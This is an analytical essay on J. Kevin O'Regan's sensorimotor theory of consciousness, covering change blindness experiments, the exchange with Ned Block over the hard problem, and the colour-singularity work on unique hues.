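# J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell" (2011): its argument and its reception

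## What is the book, and why does it begin with the eye?

*Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011) is a book by the experimental psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan about why experiences feel the way they do. O'Regan argues that seeing red or hearing a bell is a way of interacting with the world, and that the brain makes this interaction possible but doesn't produce the feeling. He calls this the sensorimotor approach and thinks it removes what many philosophers consider the hardest question about consciousness.

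O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England and moved to Paris in 1975 to work in experimental psychology at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He wrote his doctorate on eye movements in reading, then took up the old puzzle of why the world looks still although our eyes keep jumping. The book grew out of two papers. In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception* (1992), O'Regan proposed that the outside world serves as a kind of external memory, so we don't need a copy of a scene in our heads if we can get any detail by glancing at it. He and the philosopher Alva Noë, then at Santa Cruz, developed this into a general theory of seeing in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). Ned Block, another philosopher, calls the two papers the founding documents of the sensorimotor view in his published debate with O'Regan, *Discussion of J. Kevin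 O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (2012).

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as what a toothache is like for the person who has it. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A driver who can tell a passenger that the car in front is red has access to its colour. The hard problem is explaining why physical processes come with any felt experience at all. A dentist could trace the signal from the tooth to the brain and still not know why it hurts. The explanatory gap is the lack of any intelligible link between a description of brain activity and a description of how an experience feels. In a 2005 paper, O'Regan and two co-authors adopted the term from the philosopher Joseph Levine. When someone turns up a radio, for example, neurons in the listener's hearing system fire more, but nothing in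 the firing explains why more of it should feel louder.

A sensorimotor law is a regular link between what a person does and how their sensory input changes as a result. For example, a ringing phone gets louder as you walk towards it, and if you shut your eyes, the view goes blank but the ringing continues. O'Regan holds that the quality of an experience consists entirely in laws like these.

The book's published contents list fifteen chapters, five in the first part and ten in the second. Lubiszewski (2012), in *The redness of red*, a review for the journal AVANT, gives the second part alone fifteen chapters, but the library catalogue also lists fifteen for the whole book. Part one, "The feel of seeing", begins with "The catastrophe of the eye", then covers a new view of seeing, its applications, "The illusion of seeing everything" and some contentious points. Part two, "The feel of consciousness",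 first distinguishes the kinds of consciousness and isolates the difficult one, which O'Regan calls raw feel (chapters 6 to 8). Chapters 9 and 10 give the sensorimotor answer. The next three apply it to colour, sensory substitution (supplying the information of one sense through another) and the location of touch, and the last two discuss why sensations feel like something when most of what the brain does has no feel.

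### A poor camera and its missing viewer

O'Regan starts with vision because that is where it is most tempting to think of experience as a copy of the world made in the brain. As Lubiszewski recounts, he begins with Johannes Kepler, who found that the eye forms a real image on the retina, upside down and much reduced. Descartes then had to ask what happens to the image next, and his answer amounted to a performance inside the head. Such a performance needs a little man, the homunculus, to watch it, and he would need eyes and a watcher of his own, and so on without end. Hardly any scientist now defends the homunculus, but O'Regan complains that the idea still influences the questions scientists ask, above all the question of how the brain repairs the image.

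The picture would need repair. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eyeball. O'Regan and Noë put it at five to seven degrees across, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, and some 17 degrees out to the side. People judge position only half as accurately one degree from the centre of gaze as they do at the centre. Colour-sensitive cells become sparse further out, so if someone brings four or five coloured pencils in from the side and stops a few degrees short of where you are looking, you probably won't be able to tell their order. Every jump of the eye also smears and shifts the whole image, but almost nobody notices any of these defects.

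On the traditional account, the brain fills in the blind spot, evens out the colour and joins successive snapshots into one stable panorama. To join them, it needs an accurate signal of where the eye is pointing. According to the measurements O'Regan and Noë cite, this signal starts to change as much as 200 milliseconds before the eye moves and becomes accurate only about a second after the movement ends, which is too slow for eyes that move as often as ours.

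O'Regan's own answer is that there is no picture, so nothing needs repairing. If you run a hand over your face so that your nose falls between two fingers, you do not feel that the nose has gone; the gap is part of how you feel its size and shape. In the same way, the drop in input when an object crosses the blind spot is one of the regular changes that go with seeing the object. There is neural evidence against this view, since some cells in the visual cortex respond in step with the time a hole in a texture takes to disappear from view, which looks very much like filling in. In *No evidence for neural filling-in* (1998), O'Regan replied that such findings show only long-range interactions between neurons. He and Noë later accepted that the mechanisms exist but denied that they serve to complete a picture. That position is consistent, but the same recordings fit both descriptions, so they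 can't be used to choose between them.

### Feeling about in a bag

O'Regan thinks seeing is like touching things at a distance, not like having a picture of them. When you put a hand into a sack and work out by feel what is in there, only a few patches of your skin touch, say, a bottle at any one moment, yet you feel a whole bottle. You feel the whole bottle because you have a practical grasp of what would happen if you moved your hand. If you slid it up, it would close on the neck, and if you slid it down, it would meet the paper label. O'Regan and Noë take this example from Donald MacKay, whose work was the main inspiration for their theory.

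The comparison also offers a reason why a scene seems to be all there at once. Whenever you check whether you are seeing some part of it, you look, and then you do see it. The light in a refrigerator seems to be always on for the same reason. Sudden changes also draw your attention automatically, which gives you the impression that you are monitoring everything. With ordinary memory, nothing alerts you if you forget a Latin noun overnight.

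Experiments give mixed evidence on how far seeing depends on moving the eyes. In one, O'Regan and his colleague Tatjana Nazir had people learn to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, each of which vanished as soon as the eye moved off its middle. The learners needed hundreds of trials, and then often failed when a symbol appeared half a degree from where they had learnt it. But people can also pick out a target picture from a stream running at one every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë answer that people can recognise familiar pictures from a few telltale features. This explains recognition better than it explains experience, and in the 2012 debate O'Regan granted that a single flash gives "convincing visual phenomenology", because the input resembles what reaches the retina from moment to moment in ordinary looking.

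Inverting glasses provide stranger evidence. Since George Stratton in the 1890s, a few people have worn devices that turn the visual world upside down or swap left and right. At first they are helpless and struggle even to shake hands. They can get about after some days, and the world feels normal again after roughly two weeks. Until then, only parts of what they see look normal. In Ivo Kohler's experiments, a candle that looked upside down flipped upright when somebody lit it. After 18 days in reversing spectacles, one of his subjects saw the traffic on the correct side of the road but still saw the number plates in mirror writing. A subject in another study, walking around a chair, saw it on both sides of him at once, though one of the two looked rather ghostly.

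O'Regan and Noë argue that a single inner picture should not behave like this, because a plate and its lettering occupy the same part of it. If seeing is a set of skills, such as reading and reaching, each can adapt at its own pace. This seems a good argument against a single inner picture, but it is weaker against several partial representations that serve different tasks, since those would also adapt separately. It also rests on what a handful of wearers said about their own experience.

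### Missing what is in plain view

The outside-memory idea prompted a more controlled line of research. If people feel that they see everything partly because changes automatically draw their attention, then preventing this should make them miss large changes. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, altered one thing in each of 48 colour photographs of real scenes, moving an object, changing its colour or removing it. The screen showed the original twice and then the altered version twice, for 240 milliseconds each, with a grey blank of 80 milliseconds after every picture. The cycle repeated until the observer spotted the change or a minute was up. Ten people took part in each experiment, and they knew what kinds of change to expect.

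Observers needed an average of 17.1 alternations, nearly eleven seconds, to notice a change to something that nobody had mentioned when describing the scene beforehand. With some pictures they needed more than 80. Changes to things that most describers had mentioned took an average of 7.3 alternations, even though these changes covered a smaller area. Without the blanks, the average was 1.4 alternations, less than a second.

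The blank makes the whole screen flicker, which masks the local flicker that would otherwise draw attention to the change. Rensink and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Showing each picture for longer without interruption hardly helped, so observers did not simply lack time to take it in. A word naming the altered object helped a great deal, so the flicker had not made the object hard to see. In later work with an eye tracker, O'Regan and others found that people could look straight at a change as it happened and still miss it.

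This is change blindness. Rensink (2000) sets beside it a second effect, inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one thing fail to report another that they did not expect. No comparison of before and after comes into it. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed 75-second films of two teams, in white and in black, passing basketballs, and told each viewer to count one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for five seconds. Of the 192 people whose data they kept, 46 per cent noticed nothing. What viewers were looking for mattered: the black gorilla caught the eye of 58 per cent of those following the black team and only 27 per cent of those following the white. (The gorilla that stops and thumps its chest comes from a small extra condition with twelve viewers, half of whom missed it.)

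Even experts can miss a large object in plain view. O'Regan and Noë describe a flight simulator study by Richard Haines in which two of eight experienced airline pilots, using a display that projected flight data onto the windshield, landed straight through a jet standing on the runway. When they saw the recording afterwards, they could not believe it.

### Is there a picture in the brain after all?

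These experiments are strong evidence that people can report much less of a scene than they suppose, and that pointing the eyes at a thing is not enough for seeing it. They don't settle whether the brain holds a detailed representation of the scene. To report a change, a person has to remember the first picture for a moment and compare it with the second, and a failure at either step produces the same behaviour. Rensink and colleagues themselves proposed that each new picture overwrites whatever the observer was not attending to. If so, the brain could still hold plenty of detail for a short time.

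Forgetting could also explain why people fail to report the gorilla. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, suggested that people see such things but forget them at once, which he called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris think this unlikely. They cite an older study in which the film stopped while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court. Only 7 per cent of viewers reported her, against about a third when she had time to walk off, so any forgetting would have to be almost immediate. But failing to report an object doesn't mean that it didn't register. Simons and Chabris note that an object people fail to notice can still influence what they do afterwards, and Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports newer work that found evidence of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen the object.

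Wolfe's own search experiments are perhaps the best evidence for an outside memory. People searched the same unchanging display for one target after another, up to 350 times, and got no faster. Yet people who had memorised a display and searched it with nothing on the screen were faster than people who could see it. So people can form a useful inner record, but they seem not to rely on one while they can see the display, which doesn't show that the brain stores nothing.

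Commentators on the 2001 paper disagreed on the same point. Virsu and Vanni (2002), in *Perceptions as hypotheses of the outside world*, argued that conventional interpretations are enough if perceiving means activating models of the world stored in memory. Another commentary, *The absence of representations causes inconsistence in visual perception* (2001), accepted that there is no elaborate inner representation and added two groups of findings that fit the outside-memory view.

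O'Regan has also wavered over the word "illusion". In 1992 he described the felt richness of the visual world as a kind of illusion. Noë, Luiz Pessoa and Evan Thompson objected in *Beyond the grand illusion* that calling it one either assumes the picture theory or misunderstands what perceptual experience is like. Ordinary people believe that the world in front of them is detailed, which it is; they have no opinion about a detailed copy in their heads. O'Regan wrote in 1998 that vision was perhaps not an illusion but was in any case not pictorial, and in 2001 he and Noë called the paradox only apparent. Even so, the title of the book's fourth chapter uses the word again.

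Lubiszewski reports that the first part closes with a defence of the claim that the brain holds no representation of the outside world. O'Regan needs only a narrower claim. In their 2001 paper, he and Noë accept that the brain extracts sensorimotor laws, stores them and recognises which ones currently apply, and many psychologists would call all of this representation. They reject the idea of a picture-like copy whose activation gives rise to seeing. Their main reason, which does not depend on experiments, is that even a perfect copy would leave open why having it should feel like anything. They say outright that they do not offer the experiments as a test of the theory, which they regard as a framework for studying vision. They compare the theory to Faraday's field of force, which, in their account, got physics past the puzzle of action at a distance by abandoning the question.

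## How does the book separate the puzzles of consciousness, and does it dissolve the hard one?

The second part of the book turns from seeing to feeling, and O'Regan begins by setting aside what he thinks ordinary science can handle. In a 2007 chapter, *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot*, he had argued that we can envisage building access consciousness into a machine, because it is a cognitive capacity that shows up in behaviour or in tendencies to behave. He takes the same view of having a self. In *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (2010), a summary of one of O'Regan's talks with his own additions, Arrabales and O'Regan count the self among the things computational processes can account for.

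The remaining puzzle is raw feel, which O'Regan isolated in the talk with the example of red. Seeing red brings up thoughts, perhaps of blood or ripe tomatoes, and prompts behaviour such as braking. He set both aside and asked about the redness itself.

An injection illustrates the subtraction. You dread the needle, tense your arm, wince, and put off the next appointment. A scientist could study each of these reactions, and an engineer could probably build a rough version of each into a robot. But none of them seems to be the sting. The sting apparently remains after you take them all away, and nobody knows how to build it into a robot.

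Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that there is a hard problem. O'Regan reaches a similar position, but he thinks they have not convincingly explained what people mean when they talk about the sting of pain or the redness of red. He wants to keep the notion of raw feel and show that it is different from what we thought.

### The driver at the red light

In the debate with Block, O'Regan separates two tiers of access using the example of a man who is driving while deep in conversation with his partner. The man stops at a red light, but a moment later he couldn't tell you that he had seen it. At the lower tier, he makes use of the fact that the sensorimotor laws of red currently apply, and so he stops. At the upper tier, which he lacks, he would also have access to that fact. O'Regan says that a person consciously experiences red only when they have both tiers.

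O'Regan also accepts that the distracted driver experiences the red light without being conscious of it. This odd-sounding claim follows from his view that the sensorimotor laws determine what quality an experience has, while the upper tier determines whether anyone is conscious of it. Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, points out that O'Regan accepts that the laws alone can't explain why we are conscious, since a person can follow them while thinking about something else.

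O'Regan worked out the upper tier more carefully in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* (2014). He gives the example of someone washing up while absorbed in a television programme. She wipes the plate with the sponge rather than the sponge with the plate, so she is using the sponge's softness sensibly, but we wouldn't say she was conscious of it. A dishwashing robot could do the same. Even if it printed a message saying that it was checking for softness, this wouldn't prove that it was conscious of the softness, because its washing-up routine might produce the message automatically.

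O'Regan thinks the robot lacks a wider view of its situation. A person who is conscious of the softness could at any moment attend instead to the heat of the water, the noise of the television or the tiredness in her arms, or reflect that she would rather be reading a book. These other facts stay at the fringe of her awareness, ready for use. So he defines being conscious of the softness as having this wider access to the fact that her brain is exercising its practical mastery of the laws of softness. The book had described a person as cognitively accessing the fact that he is cognitively accessing something. O'Regan concedes that this repetition caused misunderstandings, because the two kinds of access differ in how cognitive they are and in how much they take in.

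O'Regan borrows the general idea from higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it. The idea also explains why his account needs a self. In his comments on the 2010 talk, he says that being conscious of a feel requires an agent with a notion of self, and that this self must have access to the fact that it is engaged in the interaction. I don't think this brings back the homunculus, at least not in its old form as an inner viewer, because this self is a set of cognitive abilities and has no picture to look at.

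### What robots, frogs and newborn babies can feel

If feel is a kind of interaction and the rest of consciousness is cognition, nothing prevents a machine from feeling. O'Regan drew this conclusion in an interview for the Convergent Science Network podcast, when the book had just come out. Asked whether the Terminator would feel pain in a vat of burning oil, he said yes. The interviewer then described a humanoid robot that squeezes objects and has a small program on top to label them hard or soft. O'Regan agreed that this robot would feel, provided that a prick from a needle in a sponge it was squeezing would interrupt whatever else it was processing. He added that where we draw the line between feeling and not feeling is a matter of choice, and that it would be "sort of racist" to deny feel to animals or machines that interact with the world much as we do.

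By 2014 O'Regan was stricter about what can feel. Thermostats, missile guidance systems, plants and the human gut all engage in sensorimotor interactions, but surely none of them feels anything. Requiring flexibility or complexity as well doesn't help, because economies have plenty of both. O'Regan therefore rejects the idea of a basic bodily feel that needs no cognition. It follows that consciousness comes in degrees, and that animals and newborn babies have less of it than adults. They may not consciously feel pain as adults do, "if at all". He calls this conclusion uncomfortable and says we must look elsewhere for reasons to give babies anaesthetics or grant animals rights.

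The robot from the interview would probably fail this later test, since it labels the sponge as soft but has nothing else to attend to and no thoughts about the washing-up. The two positions are closer if "cognition" can mean something very simple, but then it is hard to see why a frog would fail the test.

The result about babies seems to me a serious problem. O'Regan defends the upper tier by saying that it captures what people normally mean by "conscious". But people normally say that a newborn who screams at a needle is in pain, without first asking whether it could have attended to something else. He rejects basic bodily feel because nobody can say in a principled way where it would start. That is a problem for anyone who believes in it, but failing to find a boundary doesn't show that everything beyond it lacks feeling. Some of his allies want to drop the upper tier altogether. Daniel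 Hutto and Erik Myin, the philosopher who was O'Regan's source for the sponge example, think it gives in to the view of the mind that the sensorimotor approach was meant to replace.

### Why O'Regan thinks the hard problem goes away

His argument has four steps.

1. *Any mechanism in the brain leaves the question open.* Suppose scientists found neurons that fire whenever anybody sees red, and others that fire for green. We could ask what it is about the first group that gives the feel of red. Perhaps they contain a special neurotransmitter, and perhaps that substance has an extra nitrogen atom, but we could still ask why an extra nitrogen atom should feel like red. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, make the same point about rhythms. If neurons oscillating at 100 cycles a second went with red and 200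 with green, nobody could say why it wasn't the other way round.

2. *The mistake is to assume that something generates feel.* O'Regan calls this a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing as if it belonged to a different logical kind. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, compare experience with skiing. You can't ski without a brain, but the brain doesn't generate skiing, which consists in a certain continuing exchange between a skier and a slope.

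3. *Having a feel is something we do.* To feel the softness of a sponge is to press it and have it give way. To feel what it is like to drive a Porsche is to be at the wheel of a car that shoots forward when you press the accelerator and swerves at the lightest touch on the steering wheel. In a tractor, hardly anything happens.

4. *So the brain makes the interaction possible but doesn't produce the feel.* It moves the fingers, picks up the change in pressure and recognises a pattern that it has met before. Many mechanisms all over the brain contribute to this, and none of them, alone or together, is a generator of softness. If there is no generator, there is no mystery about how it works.

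If you shut your eyes for a moment while speeding along the motorway in a Porsche, lift your foot and take your hands off the wheel, very little information about the car reaches you, but you are still having the experience of driving a Porsche. The sponge example doesn't show this as well. O'Regan and his co-authors conclude that the feel consists in being engaged in driving, with a practical knowledge of what would happen if you did this or that. They prefer this example to the refrigerator light and the object in the bag, which might suggest that an experience is a string of momentary sensations. Each sensation would then need its own explanation, which would reopen the explanatory gap.

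I am not sure the Porsche example avoids this problem. When the car leaps forward, the seat shoves you in the back, and you feel the shove. The example shows convincingly that a complex feel can survive a gap in the input and that no single sensation amounts to "driving a Porsche", but it doesn't show that the complex feel contains no simpler ones. The co-authors say that the Porsche feel is less intimate and less "present" than seeing red, and the more intimate cases first made people worry about raw feel.

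Still, the approach answers some questions that a description of neurons doesn't. If feeling softness means that a sponge gives way when you press it, it makes no sense to imagine soft things feeling hard and hard things soft. We could easily imagine that swap if softness were low activity in some group of neurons and hardness high activity. The approach also explains why feels are so difficult to put into words. O'Regan thinks an experience is a skill whose details we have no access to, much as you can whistle a tune without knowing where your tongue goes for the high notes.

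### The vital spirit

O'Regan's favourite precedent is how biologists explained life. At the beginning of the twentieth century, vitalists thought that living things must contain a special force or spirit, because chemistry alone could never produce life. Biologists found neither the spirit nor a chemical substitute for it. They came to use "alive" for organisms that do certain things, such as reproducing and metabolising, and then explained these things one at a time. Whether a virus is alive became a matter of definition. O'Regan proposes doing the same with feel. When the podcast interviewer asked him for one law to remember, he answered "abandon reification", meaning that we should stop treating experience as a thing.

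In their debate, Block offered water as a rival comparison. Water comes out of taps and falls from the sky, but these facts are superficial, and all water shares the deeper property of being H2O. He thinks that experiences of red likewise share something deeper than how people behave, presumably a brain state. O'Regan replied that this would be right if experience were a thing like water. Life is different, because we can imagine living creatures made of quite different materials, which would share with us what they do. He groups experience with force, pressure and the notion of a predator, which are useful to science although nobody can hold one in a test tube. But neither comparison can settle the matter, since each is apt only if the person making it is already right about what experience is.

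The analogy with life has a further weakness. Vitalists wondered how matter could do what living things do, such as grow, heal and reproduce, and once biologists had explained this, no puzzle remained. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, uses this difference to answer comparisons with vitalism. He argues that we can explain everything a person does and still ask why doing it feels like something.

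O'Regan suspects that such resistance comes from fear. A century ago people felt threatened by the idea that life might be a chemical process, and now, he says, they keep the notion of consciousness vague so that no machine can ever qualify. This may be true of some people, but it doesn't fit Block very well, since he is content for experience to be a physical state of the brain. An argument can also be sound even if fear motivates its author.

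### A definition or an explanation?

Towards the end of the debate, O'Regan says that the sponge example provides "in some sense" a definition of feel, not an explanation. By this definition, feeling softness means squeezing a sponge and having access to the fact that this is going on. In a 2014 chapter, he repeats that the approach is not really a theory that provides explanations, and calls it a way of thinking that breaks consciousness into pieces scientists can work on. Yet in the same chapter he denies that he is explaining qualia away and claims to explain why they are as they are.

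Scientists often make progress by redefining a word, and O'Regan asks readers to judge his definition by the research it leads to. But a definition alone can't show that it covers what puzzled people in the first place. Defining toothache as holding your jaw and asking for a dentist would also remove the mystery of toothache, but it would leave out the pain. O'Regan's definition is much richer than that, but he still needs some reason to think it leaves nothing out.

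Block asks O'Regan why it is any less mysterious that a mode of interaction should go with a particular feel than that a brain state should. He also considers the softness example trivial, because a dictionary defines "soft" as yielding readily to touch or pressure, and "feeling" a sponge can simply mean handling it. Feeling hot or being in pain, he objects, requires no activity. Block adds that he can accept everything O'Regan says about sponges, because he too thinks that feeling something soft involves representing an activity. The example therefore doesn't support either view over the other.

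O'Regan readily agrees that the case of softness is trivial and thinks this helps him, because the words we use for an interaction, such as "it gives way when I press it", are already close to the words we use for the experience. Descriptions of neural activity lack this closeness, so anyone who starts from the brain has to add an arbitrary rule linking a particular activity to a particular feel. He admits that the link between interaction and experience is much harder to see for red. In 2014 he extends the admission to smell, and perhaps to hearing and to being touched while you keep still, since none of these seems to involve acting on the world. He calls it a "wager" that all sensations will nevertheless turn out to be like softness.

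Silverman distinguishes between asking why an experience has one quality and not another and asking why there is any experience at all. O'Regan's reply seems to me to explain why soft feels the opposite of hard better than any list of active neurons could. But closeness of vocabulary doesn't help much in explaining why squeezing a sponge should feel like anything, because "soft" describes both what the sponge does and how it feels to squeeze it. A mechanical gripper can measure what the sponge does, but we still need to know whether it thereby feels the softness.

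O'Regan acknowledges the difficulty in the 2014 chapter, where he remarks that being conscious of the fact that a sponge is soft, which you could learn from a book, is not the same as feeling it. He complains that higher-order theories avoid this problem. He answers it by arguing that someone squeezing a sponge can access many other facts, for example that the information is coming through touch and through this particular hand, and that a sudden prick could seize her attention. He holds that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than potential conscious access to all of these facts. The proposal has substance because it depends on bodiliness and the other properties that mark real contact with the world. But it answers a worry about access to one fact by adding access to more facts, which probably won't satisfy anyone who had the worry.

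A defender of the hard problem will reject O'Regan's third step, which says that having a feel simply is engaging in an interaction. She can agree that no brain mechanism explains its own feel, since that is the hard problem, and that feel is not a substance the brain gives off. But she will say that she can imagine a zombie, a creature that squeezes sponges exactly as we do and has every kind of access O'Regan asks for, but feels nothing. O'Regan has to answer that she is contradicting herself, because a creature that does all this is by definition feeling softness. She can then ask him what he asked the neuroscientists in his first step: why does this give that feel?

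Frank Jackson's story of a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any raises the same problem. She could know all the sensorimotor laws of red and, it seems, still not know what red looks like. Silverman, who wants to defend the sensorimotor approach, replies with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that to experience a colour is just to experience being able to tell it apart from other colours. This is a fair description of what the scientist is missing, but it still relies on the notion of experience, which is what needs explaining.

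Ruling out plain brain activity as an explanation of experience doesn't establish the sensorimotor approach, because interaction isn't the only alternative. Silverman mentions representationalism, the view that an experience feels as it does because of what a brain state represents. Silverman objects to this view because nobody has shown that representational content is more than a useful fiction or a stipulation of scientists, whereas a toothache is real whatever scientists stipulate. A defender of the hard problem could make much the same objection to O'Regan's definition.

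## Why does red feel different from a bell, and what is the evidence?

O'Regan argues that red feels different from a bell because seeing and hearing follow different sensorimotor laws. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, list how each kind of input changes when a person moves. If you are facing a red door with a bell ringing above it, blinking makes the door vanish for an instant but doesn't affect the ringing. Moving only your eyes shifts the door's image across your retinas, again without changing the sound. Turning your head does change the sound, because one ear moves towards the bell and the other away from it. When you walk up to the door, its image expands and the ringing grows louder in both ears.

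If these laws alone make an experience visual or auditory, it doesn't matter in itself which nerve carries the signal or which part of the brain receives it. If a signal from the skin changed with your movements the way light does, and your brain could pick up the pattern, you should have a visual experience.

The difference between red and blue is harder to explain, since blinking blocks both. O'Regan and his co-authors suggest that part of it comes from the eye's structure. A pigment covers the centre of the retina and the colour-sensitive cells are unevenly spread, so when you look towards or away from a coloured patch, the input changes in a way that depends on the colour. They attribute the rest to movements of the viewer or the object. If you tilt a sheet of paper near a window, it reflects more bluish light from the sky at some angles and more yellowish sunlight or reddish lamplight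 at others, and a red sheet alters this mixture differently from a blue one.

Hardly anyone looking at a red sheet could state any of this, which fits O'Regan's view that we can't put redness into words because we have no access to the details of the skill. In his summary of the book in O'Regan and Block, he lists what we do have access to: that the laws are those of red and not green, that the experience is happening now, and that it is visual.

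O'Regan and colleagues think that anyone who says the brain generates sensations will struggle to explain why some of them can't be described. But such a view seems able to explain this. If redness were a pattern of activity in the visual cortex, and the parts of the brain responsible for speech received only the result, "red", we would still be unable to describe it.

### Why a noise has a feel and a thought doesn't

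These laws might explain how sensations differ, but they don't explain why sensations feel like something when thoughts, and most of what the brain does to run the body, apparently don't. O'Regan answers that real contact with the world has four properties. Bodiliness is the degree to which moving your body changes the sensory input. Insubordinateness is the degree to which the input changes outside your control, as when a bird flies across your view. Grabbiness is the power of a sensory event to seize your attention automatically, as when somebody drops a plate behind you. Richness is the large amount of detail the real world offers, as when a closer look at a real carpet reveals detail that an imagined carpet lacks.

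| | Bodiliness | Insubordinateness | Grabbiness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | high | high | high | high |
| Hearing | high | high | high | high |
| Touch | high | fairly high | high | fairly high |
| Thought | none | none | none | low |
| Control of heartbeat | very low | doubtful | none | low |

The ratings for bodiliness and grabbiness follow O'Regan and colleagues, who plotted experiences on these two scales. The ratings for richness are based only on its definition. In his 2014 chapter, O'Regan drops richness from the list and says that none of the other three properties applies to automatic bodily processes. That is doubtful for insubordinateness. Your heart speeds up at a loud bang whether you want it to or not, so the signals that track it escape your control. But those signals aren't closely linked to your movements and usually can't interrupt your thinking.

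The two scales work quite well on some less obvious cases. Moving a leg changes the signals from its muscles and joints, but these signals rarely seize your attention, and you know where your leg is without feeling much. A headache does seize your attention, but you can do little with your body to change it, whereas you can pull a burning finger out of the fire. The co-authors suggest that this is why a headache seems to be somewhere vaguely inside. They also apply the scales to the feeling of having money. You can act on it by going to the bank, but nothing alerts you when the account is empty, so it ranks as only slightly sensory.

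The scales can also distinguish between experiences of the same object. A teapot in full view has the strongest presence, because every move you make changes how it looks and any change in it catches your eye. If a box half hides the teapot, the hidden part still seems to be there to some extent, since leaning over would reveal it. If the teapot is in the next room, you only know that it is there.

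All this is plausible, but the co-authors rated the experiences themselves, already knowing which ones people say have a feel. They describe the properties as measurable, but the plot contains no measurements. A tune stuck in your head is a harder case than a thought about arithmetic, because it starts without your choosing it and is hard to stop. O'Regan could reply that this is why the tune seems more like a real sound than the arithmetic does.

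### The 2023 version

In *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*, O'Regan (2023) reorganises the scheme around where an experience seems to be and how strongly it imposes itself on us.

O'Regan argues that an experience seems to be of the outside world when it is bodily, insubordinate and also has a property he calls interruptibility, which means that something can come between you and what you perceive. For example, a bus can pass between you and a shop window, and a closed door can muffle a voice. He says music through headphones seems to be inside your head because turning your head no longer changes the difference between the sounds reaching each ear.

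Grabbiness now belongs to the second question, under "imposingness", which covers every way in which an experience takes control of our movements, attention or motives. O'Regan also distinguishes being interrupted, as when a bang stops what you are doing, from being guided, as when a small movement at the edge of your view draws your eyes to it and helps you see it. This guidance is part of his earlier explanation of why a whole scene seems to be there at once. Touch has nothing quite like it, so you don't feel the softness of your socks until you think about them.

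The results are less convincing for some experiences than for others:

- *Afterimages.* The patch you see after looking at a bright lamp goes wherever your eyes go, does little by itself except fade, and can't disappear behind anything. O'Regan concludes that after a moment's thought we attribute it to ourselves. That is true of what we come to believe. But the patch still seems to hang in front of us or lie on the wall, so the three properties predict our verdict better than they predict how the thing looks.
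- *Smell.* The molecules have to touch the lining of the nose, and sniffing changes the signal more slowly and less reversibly than turning the head changes a view. O'Regan therefore places smells near the nose, with only a slight outward quality. In 2005 he and his co-authors had ranked smell beside sight and hearing, with some hesitation. The new rating suits the taste of wine at the back of the nose, but someone who smells burning will probably go and look for the fire.
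- *Hunger.* Eating relieves hunger only slowly, and nothing outside can suddenly interrupt it, so it counts as a state of the body. O'Regan sets aside the stomach cramps as a separate bodily sensation and says that what remains is perhaps mainly a motivation to eat. On his account, a lack of food doesn't cause a feeling that then makes us want to eat. The lack makes us want to eat, and "hunger" is our name for noticing this.

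Many people will object that O'Regan's account of hunger leaves out the feeling itself, and he expects this. He replies that hunger also seems to be located in us and gradually takes over our attention, and that these two facts are a large part of what we mean when we say we really feel it. He offers no new experiments and calls the analysis a first sketch, but one of his suggestions can be tested. He suggests that signals from the five familiar senses should have a direct route for interrupting thinking, probably in the front of the brain, and that signals about balance and limb position should not. However, a theory that places experience in the brain could easily accommodate that result too.

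### Which colours are special?

The most exact work on the approach concerns colour. Red and blue seem elementary, while yellowish green seems a mixture, and nobody has found a mechanism in the visual system that matches these judgements. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for the explanation in how surfaces change light. Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, explained the method, repeated it with largely the same data and tested its limits.

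The eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, or cone, so as far as colour is concerned it reduces any light to three numbers. Let *u* be the three cone responses to the light falling on a surface, and *v* the three responses to the light the surface reflects. When the lighting changes, both change. Philipona and O'Regan found that for each surface they are linked by a single rule,

*v* ≈ *A u*,

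where *A* is a grid of three by three numbers that belongs to that surface. This is surprising, because two lights can produce the same three cone responses and still contain different wavelengths, which a surface might reflect differently. The rule works because natural daylight varies in only about three independent ways. The lights in the 2015 study included 99 measurements of daylight from Granada and 238 from forests in Maryland. In the original work, the rule failed to account for at most about 1.5 per cent of the variation for any surface.

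A grid like *A* typically has three directions in which it only scales the signal up or down. The three scaling factors are its eigenvalues, here called λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ from largest to smallest. A grey surface dims everything equally, so its three eigenvalues are the same. Now take a surface with eigenvalues of, say, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.04. It almost wipes out two of the three directions, and however much the lighting varies, the reflected signal stays close to a single line. With 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02, it stays close to a flat plane. Philipona and O'Regan call such surfaces singular and measure how singular they are with an index:

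index = the larger of λ₁/λ₂ and λ₂/λ₃.

The grey surface scores 1. The other two examples, whose numbers are only illustrations, score 12 and 25.

They calculated the index for 320 chips from the Munsell collection, a standard set of colour samples. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each in the strongest colour available. The index peaked at a red, a yellow, a green and a blue. The red, green and blue chips reduced the signal almost to a line, and the yellow chip reduced it to a plane.

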